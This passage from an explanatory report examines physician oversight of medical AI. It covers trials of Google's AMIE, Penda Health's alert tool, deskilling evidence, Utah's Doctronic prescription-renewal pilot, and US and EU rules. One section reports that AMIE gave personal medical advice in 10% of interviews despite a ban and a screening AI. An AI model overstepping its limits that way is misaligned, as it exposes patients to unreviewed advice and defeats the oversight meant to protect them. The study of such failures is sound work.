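Time pressure may not make doctors give in to a mistaken AI much more often, but it may make their errors larger. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they then moved their estimates across a critical threshold, which corrected a mistake 29 times and introduced one 38 times. Under time pressure, the rate of harmful switches stayed at about 7%, but the experts' estimates were further from the truth.

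The results from real clinics are more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's report before the visit with those of doctors who hadn't. A classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets of notes, and diagnoses, tests and treatments did not differ significantly. The doctors evidently didn't copy the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But doctors who barely read the report would produce the same result, and they wouldn't catch its mistakes.

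### Google's AMIE under a doctor's oversight

Google has tested having a physician approve every output of AMIE, its LLM system for medical conversations. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) describes a version that interviews patients but is not allowed to give them a diagnosis or personal medical advice. It drafts a medical note and a message to the patient. A primary care physician then edits and approves the drafts, or asks to speak to the patient.

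The researchers hired actors to play patients in 60 scenarios. Two groups of clinicians, one of early-career physicians and one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, did the same interviews under the same restrictions as AMIE. The supervising physicians didn't know who had written each draft. Independent physicians rated the overall result, including the supervisor's edits and decision, as good in 68% of AMIE's cases, compared with 35% and 43% for the two human groups. Supervising AMIE took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

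Supervisors' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in fewer than 7% of scenarios and made them worse in about 22%. When people wrote the drafts, the same supervisors improved the diagnoses in 17% to 20% of scenarios. Some of their changes to AMIE's notes were useful, such as removing invented details or adding an instruction to send the patient for urgent care. A hospital might accept slightly worse diagnoses if more patients who need urgent care get it in time. Vedadi and colleagues caution that this way of working was new to the clinicians, so the study probably underestimates how well they could do it.

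Two other results show the limits of having a doctor approve the AI's draft. AMIE gave personal medical advice in 10% of the interviews, despite the ban and a second AI that screened its messages, and the advice reached patients before any doctor saw it. AMIE also asked about only 64% of the warning signs that examiners considered important, and a supervisor can't review answers to questions that AMIE didn't ask. Both human groups asked about fewer of these signs.

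Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a later version in a Boston primary care clinic. Physicians watched patients' conversations live and never had to stop one. They were to stop a conversation if the patient was in danger, was distressed by the AI or asked to stop, or if the AI might cause harm. The paper describes three occasions when a physician spoke up: to ask more about symptoms and rule out an emergency, to clarify when to seek emergency care, and to correct the date of an operation.

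Two of those three remarks concerned emergencies, even though clinic staff had already screened out anyone who seemed to need emergency care. The study also excluded pregnant patients and mental health problems. Having a doctor watch every conversation doesn't save doctors any time, so it makes sense for a trial but not for routine use.

The patient's own doctor was meant to be a second check. But in 16 of the 60 surveys these doctors returned, they reported having no chance to read the transcript or summary before the appointment. When a resident saw the patient, the transcript went to the resident and not to the senior doctor who had to approve the plan, although a physician was nominally supervising in all of these cases.

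Evaluators who didn't know the source rated AMIE and the doctors about equally on their lists of diagnoses and on safety, but they found the doctors' own plans more practical and cost-effective. A physician may improve an AI's plan more by making it practical, for example by knowing which tests the patient can get this week, than by correcting the diagnosis.

### Penda Health's AI Consult in Kenya

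In the largest trial, an AI checked the clinician instead of the clinician checking the AI. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its AI Consult tool reads the record as the clinician fills it in and automatically gives advice, with a red alert when it detects something that may be wrong or harmful. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Penda wanted the tool to step in at important decisions without causing alert fatigue, where clinicians see so many warnings that they stop reading them.

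In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool. These officers treated 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Clinical officers provide much of Kenya's primary care and hold a three-year diploma, but they aren't physicians. The researchers came mainly from Kenyan and British institutions and included Penda staff.

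Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of those in the other group. The groups were unevenly spread across the clinics, and after adjustment for this, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI. But the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the tool may have had no effect. Independent reviewers attributed no serious harm to it. Clinical officers with the tool wrote better notes, and experts were more likely to judge their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, and the AI cost about four cents per patient.

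An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts. It rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 of them and unsafe to some degree in 42. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged their response unjustified in 716 cases. Even if those included all 82 cases of neutral or unsafe advice, the other 634 involved good advice, so the main problem was that clinicians didn't fully act on it.

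This looks like the opposite of automation bias, but the physicians in the Pakistani trial saw the AI's advice before they had made up their minds. The Kenyan clinicians had already written something down when an alert flagged it as wrong, and they had other patients waiting. People seem to accept a suggestion more readily than a correction. A supervisor who reads the AI's draft first is in the same position as the Pakistani physicians, which is riskier when the AI is wrong.

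### Loss of skill

Supervision could also wear itself out if, as Succi fears, relying on AI erodes the skills that doctors need to check it.

The usual evidence comes from a study by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues of Polish colonoscopy centers that had introduced AI to help find polyps. They compared the colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, HMP Global Learning Network reports. The confidence interval for this 6-percentage-point drop was 1.6 to 10.5 points, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News, in comments carried by The Hospitalist, that they had thought there might be a small effect, and that the size of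 the drop was especially notable because every doctor in the study had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Critics object mainly that the study was observational. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that factors other than AI may have influenced the result. For example, if doctors used AI for the patients most likely to have polyps, there would be fewer polyps to find in the remaining patients. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Catherine Menon of the University of Hertfordshire called the study the first real-world data that "might potentially indicate" a loss of skill from AI in diagnostic colonoscopy.

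The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, however, describes a study of AI-assisted colonoscopy by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring signal. AI may help some doctors get better at spotting polyps and make others lazy, perhaps depending on whether they look for the polyp before the software marks it.

Spotting a polyp on a moving image is also different from working out why someone is breathless, so the Polish figures are no basis for predicting how LLMs will affect diagnosis. But even a modest loss would matter. In the example with 1,000 cases, if the doctor's own accuracy fell from 70% to 64% and nothing else changed, wrong final answers would rise from 152 to about 175. The hospital might not notice, because the doctor with AI would still be much more accurate than the doctor used to be alone.

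### What a hospital would need to specify

Requiring a physician to supervise the AI leaves most of the important decisions open. A hospital that wanted to follow Succi's advice would first have to define the AI's task narrowly enough to test, for example as "a list of possible causes for adults with new breathlessness, after the examination and before any scan" rather than "diagnosis." It would also have to decide which patients to exclude and how to identify them. In the Boston study, two patients' pregnancy-related or mental health problems came to light only once they were talking to AMIE, because the reason recorded for their visit was not what they wanted to discuss.

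The reviewer should be able to do the task without the AI and should be responsible for the decision. If a resident reads the transcript and a senior doctor signs the plan, the hospital has to get the transcript to both. It also has to account for the time review takes. Requiring a doctor to read every draft accomplishes little if a quarter of the doctors have no time to open it, so the hospital needs to limit the number of drafts per reviewer and plan for days when that limit is exceeded.

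The best-supported timing is for the doctor and the AI to make separate lists before either sees the other's. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in the overall score between showing the AI's answer first or second, but separate lists avoid the AI's tendency to agree with the doctor and preserve some of the doctor's practice. Advice that arrives while the doctor is still thinking needs particular care. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, which tested suggestions during a simulated visit, reports signs of over-reliance. For anything urgent, the hospital must set a deadline for the review and say what happens if nobody meets it, so that a breathless patient isn't left waiting for a signature.

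The doctor needs the authority to overrule the AI, but the Kenyan results suggest that unlimited freedom to dismiss it has drawbacks. A hospital could let doctors reject most suggestions with one click but ask for a short reason when they dismiss a warning about a clot or a heart attack. It would have to keep such warnings rare, or doctors would soon enter reasons without thinking. Someone also needs the power to switch the tool off based on criteria agreed in advance, as the Boston supervisors had for each conversation.

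Outcomes are the hardest part to specify because the worst ones are rare. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations in which a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions, far more than most hospitals could enroll. A single hospital could instead count clots diagnosed within two weeks of a visit that missed them, and scans that found nothing. To measure the two rates in the example, it could give reviewers test cases with known errors, clearly separated from real patients' care. It would then record how often reviewers catch the errors and how often they reject sound advice. Some of those cases should come without AI advice, to show whether the hospital's doctors are getting worse at working alone.

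## Where AI may already act without a doctor

Utah has gone further than any other US state in letting AI act in patient care. In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce described its pilot as the first state-approved program in which an AI can "legally participate in medical decision-making for prescription renewals." Under the plan, doctors would eventually check only a sample of renewals.

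### The agreement with Doctronic

Utah and Doctronic signed the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* in October 2025, more than two months before they announced it. It runs for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. Doctronic's AI may renew a medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. The AI may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances such as opioids, which the law restricts because people can misuse them.

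About 190 medicines are eligible, most of them common long-term drugs such as lisinopril for blood pressure, metformin for diabetes, sertraline for depression and birth control pills. The list also includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms but can also cause them. If doctors found a clot in the breathless patient's lung and prescribed apixaban, the patient could later renew it through Doctronic. That renewal may be routine, but a mistake could lead to another clot or serious bleeding.

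The patient verifies their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks Surescripts, an electronic prescription network, for a more recent prescription. The AI then asks why the patient takes the drug and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests the drug requires. If the answers meet its guidelines, the AI approves the renewal.

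The AI renewing a prescription must pass the case to a physician if the information conflicts, the case is too complex or the patient may have a complication from the drug. The patient can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI and can also refer the case to a physician.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy |
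| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterward |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, and escalated cases each quarter |

These numbers come from the company's proposal, which is part of the agreement. However, Mondaq's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* and Nonalgorithmic both apply the threshold of 250 renewals to each class of drug. The list has at least nine classes, so physicians would have to check at least 2,250 renewals in advance instead of 250. This much stricter test would be more sensible, because 250 correct decisions about blood pressure pills reveal little about how the AI handles blood thinners.

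If physicians found no unsafe renewals among 250 decisions in one class, the true rate of unsafe renewals could still be as high as about 1.2%.

### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the program only after it had started. On April 20, 2026, 11 of its 14 members (eight physicians and three physician assistants) urged the state to suspend the program immediately. They argued that every refill needs clinical judgment and objected that the state had not consulted them. They wanted people with medical backgrounds to review such proposals before launch.

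The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan and that a physician was approving every renewal. It added that the board's role was advisory and that the board should have agreed on such a letter in a public meeting. It invited the board to help review the pilot's data and future proposals. Doctronic defended the program as a safe way to expand access to care.

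Physician approval was a good reason not to stop the program that day, but it did not address the board's concern about what would happen once that approval ended. The makeup of the program's oversight body did not ease that concern either. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Perrone (2026) reported that the body consisted of five AI specialists, none of them doctors.

### Results so far

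The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that, after about three months, the state knew of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had analyzed the cases in which its AI and the physicians disagreed and rated none as worse than "minor-to-moderate risk." Outside testers who attacked the system found possible vulnerabilities, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later stages.

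The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained less favorable figures for January through September, which KUER published. According to Nonalgorithmic, the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests patients made. It may have been appropriately cautious, or many requests may have failed for technical reasons or involved ineligible drugs. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and had safety concerns.

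Thirteen cases would be more than 2% of the completed renewals but only about 0.6% of all requests, so the rate depends on how many the physicians reviewed. Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. A high agreement rate is easy to reach if most patients are stable and taking a drug that suits them. It would be more useful to know how often the AI approved a renewal that a doctor would have refused, and how much harm that could have done. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the figures for the state.

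In July, Perrone reported that doctors still reviewed every order and that the company expected to switch to fully automated refills soon. It is unclear whether it had done so by December. If the threshold is 250 completed renewals per drug class, at most two classes could have reached it by the end of September. The original agreement was due to expire in October. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) described the pilot as still running on December 1, so the state has presumably extended the agreement.

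Utah has also approved more pilots. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) names three other companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reports that Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on. The new pilots include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026). The acne program goes beyond renewals because the AI must determine whether a rash is acne and can issue a patient's first prescription, although KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that doctors must review every case.

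### How a renewal differs from a diagnosis

When a prescription is renewed, a clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, so the AI only has to decide whether there is a reason not to continue. The 80% failure rate that the Mass General Brigham researchers found on differential diagnosis is therefore almost no help in estimating how often Doctronic's AI would wrongly renew a blood pressure pill. Doctronic also uses a system built for renewals, rather than the off-the-shelf models the researchers tested.

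Their findings become more relevant when a patient gives an unexpected answer. Suppose a woman with asthma asks to renew albuterol, an inhaled drug on Utah's list, and mentions that she has needed it more often this month. Her asthma may be getting worse, or she may have heart failure or a clot in the lung. The AI only has to recognize that the request is no longer routine and pass it to a physician, which is easier than listing every possible cause. But a model that attributed her increased use to asthma might renew the inhaler.

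Some renewals also come up before any doctor has decided whether the patient should keep taking the drug. Doctors often stop a blood thinner after three to six months if the clot had a temporary cause, such as surgery. A patient who feels well and answers every question honestly could keep renewing a drug that a doctor would have stopped. The agreement reduces this risk by limiting the number of renewals before the patient has to see a clinician.

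Missing information may be a bigger problem than poor reasoning. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) notes that a prescription renewal can depend on overdue laboratory work or a change in the patient's condition. Doctronic's AI asks whether the patient has had the necessary tests, but a patient may not know that a result was abnormal. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers who wrote in JAMA Internal Medicine in August that public materials do not show that the AI has access to test results or doctors' notes. Without that access, they wrote, its rules cannot escalate a case based on what those records contain.

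In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had considered whether the pilot should require access to a patient's existing health record. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compared the information available to the AI with what clinicians usually have when they renew prescriptions. The comparison is reasonable because some clinicians approve refills without opening the record, but they can open it when something worries them, and Doctronic's AI may not be able to.

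### Who is responsible for a bad renewal

Utah agreed not to take action against Doctronic for conduct that state licensing law would otherwise prohibit. It gave similar protection to clinicians who are named as prescribers on the renewals but have no direct contact with the patient. Patients keep their right to sue under the agreement, and Doctronic must cover the state's costs if someone brings a claim over the pilot.

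Using that right may be difficult. The researchers in JAMA Internal Medicine found that Doctronic's terms of service deny that a physician–patient relationship exists, cap damages and require patients to arbitrate individually. The terms also exempt the company's AI from the usual duty to keep a medical record and give patients access to it, though a patient might need that record to prove what went wrong. Doctronic does carry malpractice insurance, and JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* suggests that this coverage could influence how courts and regulators assign responsibility.

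Few states have settled the question by law. According to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026), many introduced bills on liability for harm from AI tools, but none had passed by the middle of the year. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group, that would make the AI company itself a licensed provider. A provider–patient relationship would exist whenever a patient relied on its service. The company would take on a doctor's obligations, but it would also automatically receive a provisional license if the state did not decide within 90 days. Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa.

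### Utah's draft bill

On November 24, 2026, Utah's AI office published draft language for a clinical AI bill that it had prepared with state representative Dave Shallenberger for the 2027 legislative session. The office calls the text "not set in stone." According to Nonalgorithmic, the draft divides clinical AI into three classes based on what the AI does before a clinician decides.

| Class | What the AI does | Conditions |
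|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Drafts notes or suggests a diagnosis | A licensed provider must decide before any clinical action |
| Directive | Takes a clinical action before review, following an approved protocol | Only under a temporary agreement with the state |
| Integrated autonomous | Diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review | Only under a temporary agreement with the state |

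A review is meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the output for that particular patient before the patient receives it, and has the authority to change or reject it. Checking a sample, checking afterward, or confirming only that a form is complete doesn't count. An arrangement in which the output goes ahead unless someone stops it doesn't count either. A review also doesn't count if the clinician has too many outputs, or too little time or information, to judge them.

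This definition is stricter than the Mass General Brigham recommendation, which did not specify how a clinician should supervise. It would also apply to Utah's own pilot. Doctronic's first stage could qualify as assistive if physicians had enough time and information. In the later stages, physicians would review renewals after they took effect or check only a sample, so the AI could operate only under a temporary agreement.

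Hospitals would have to record in writing which version of each tool they run, which patients they use it on, who may act on its output, when a clinician must review it and who is responsible if it fails. They could not require clinicians to use AI as a condition of employment. The Doctronic agreement already requires the company to tell patients that they are dealing with AI, how the company will use their data and how to complain to the state. AMA's *State legislative update* reports that several other states also require disclosure in some circumstances.

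The liability rules depend on whether a clinician reviews the output first. A clinician who acts on wrong advice would have a presumption in their favor if nothing in the system could reasonably have revealed the error. A patient could overcome it by showing that a reasonable provider would have noticed the error. The presumption would not protect the hospital or the developer. When an AI acts before review, the patient could sue anyone who controls it, including the developer, as a health care provider for malpractice and recover the full damages from any one of them. State agreements could not waive this liability.

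These rules would give companies a strong reason to test an autonomous system carefully. Their effect on supervising doctors is less certain, because the presumption helps a doctor who follows wrong advice but does not seem to help one who rejects correct advice. Jurors may already be harder on doctors who overrule AI. Nonalgorithmic describes an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues in which 652 adults considered the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When the case involved no AI, 56.3% sided with the patient. The share was 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed, and 48.8% when participants also learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms.

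A doctor who expects to face such a jury has a reason to accept the AI's advice even when it seems wrong, which defeats the purpose of supervision. In a second experiment, about 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. Recording an independent opinion first may therefore give doctors some protection in court as well as preserve their judgment.

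These experiments measure how people assign blame, not whether they want AI in their own care. In a Pew survey from December 2022, 60% of US adults said they would be uncomfortable if their own provider relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatments. Most had never used a chatbot then, so opinions may have changed.

### Federal rules

Under US law, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports health professionals. To qualify, the software must work from medical information such as symptoms and test results, and may not analyze medical images or signals. It must also let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

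On January 6, 2026, the day Utah announced its pilot, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relaxed its interpretation of this exemption in guidance on clinical decision support. Under its 2022 guidance, software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options generally counted as a device. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. An LLM that suggests causes of breathlessness to a doctor could qualify for the exemption if the doctor can check its reasons, though the law doesn't require the doctor to do so. An LLM that reads the patient's CT scan could not qualify.

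The exemption does not cover software that advises patients. Companies instead keep consumer chatbots outside the device rules by presenting them as sources of information, as OpenAI does in its disclaimer for ChatGPT Health. A disclaimer alone does not determine whether the rules apply, because the FDA can also consider a product's design and advertising. Still, someone at home without a doctor may be using a product that the FDA has never reviewed for the advice it gives.

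Prescribing raises a separate problem because federal law requires a licensed practitioner to authorize prescription drugs, and Utah can waive only its own rules. Naming a clinician as the prescriber may help Doctronic meet the federal requirement, even if that clinician never looks at the request. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signaled it does not plan to intervene. Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, suggested in MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that renewals may count as the practice of medicine, which states regulate. But the agency could change its mind, so a company planning to expand to other states cannot rely on the FDA's restraint indefinitely.

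Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced the Healthy Technology Act (H.R. 238) in January 2025. The bill would let AI qualify as a prescriber if the state authorized it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorized the technology. The FDA requirement is stricter than Utah's, because the FDA has not approved Doctronic's system for prescribing. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

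Other federal measures would make AI easier to use. Nonalgorithmic describes a draft bill from Senator Bill Cassidy that would have Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, test paying for AI that performs a clinical function on its own. Under a new federal rule, certified health record systems will no longer have to disclose how their predictive tools were built and how well they perform, starting December 28. Utah's draft would require hospitals to obtain that information before using a tool, which may be harder once vendors no longer have to provide it.

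### The European Union's approach

The European Union treats more of this software as a medical device than the United States does. Under the EU's device regulation, an independent body must usually assess software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment before it can be sold, even if a doctor makes the final decision. The EU has no broad equivalent of the US exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can check.

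The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including AI medical devices that need a third-party assessment. Developers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, recognize automation bias, reject their output and stop them. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to start in August 2027, but in 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year.

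Even then, the AI Act will not require a doctor to approve every output. A hospital could meet its oversight rule by having trained staff monitor a system and intervene when necessary. Utah's draft would not count this as meaningful review.
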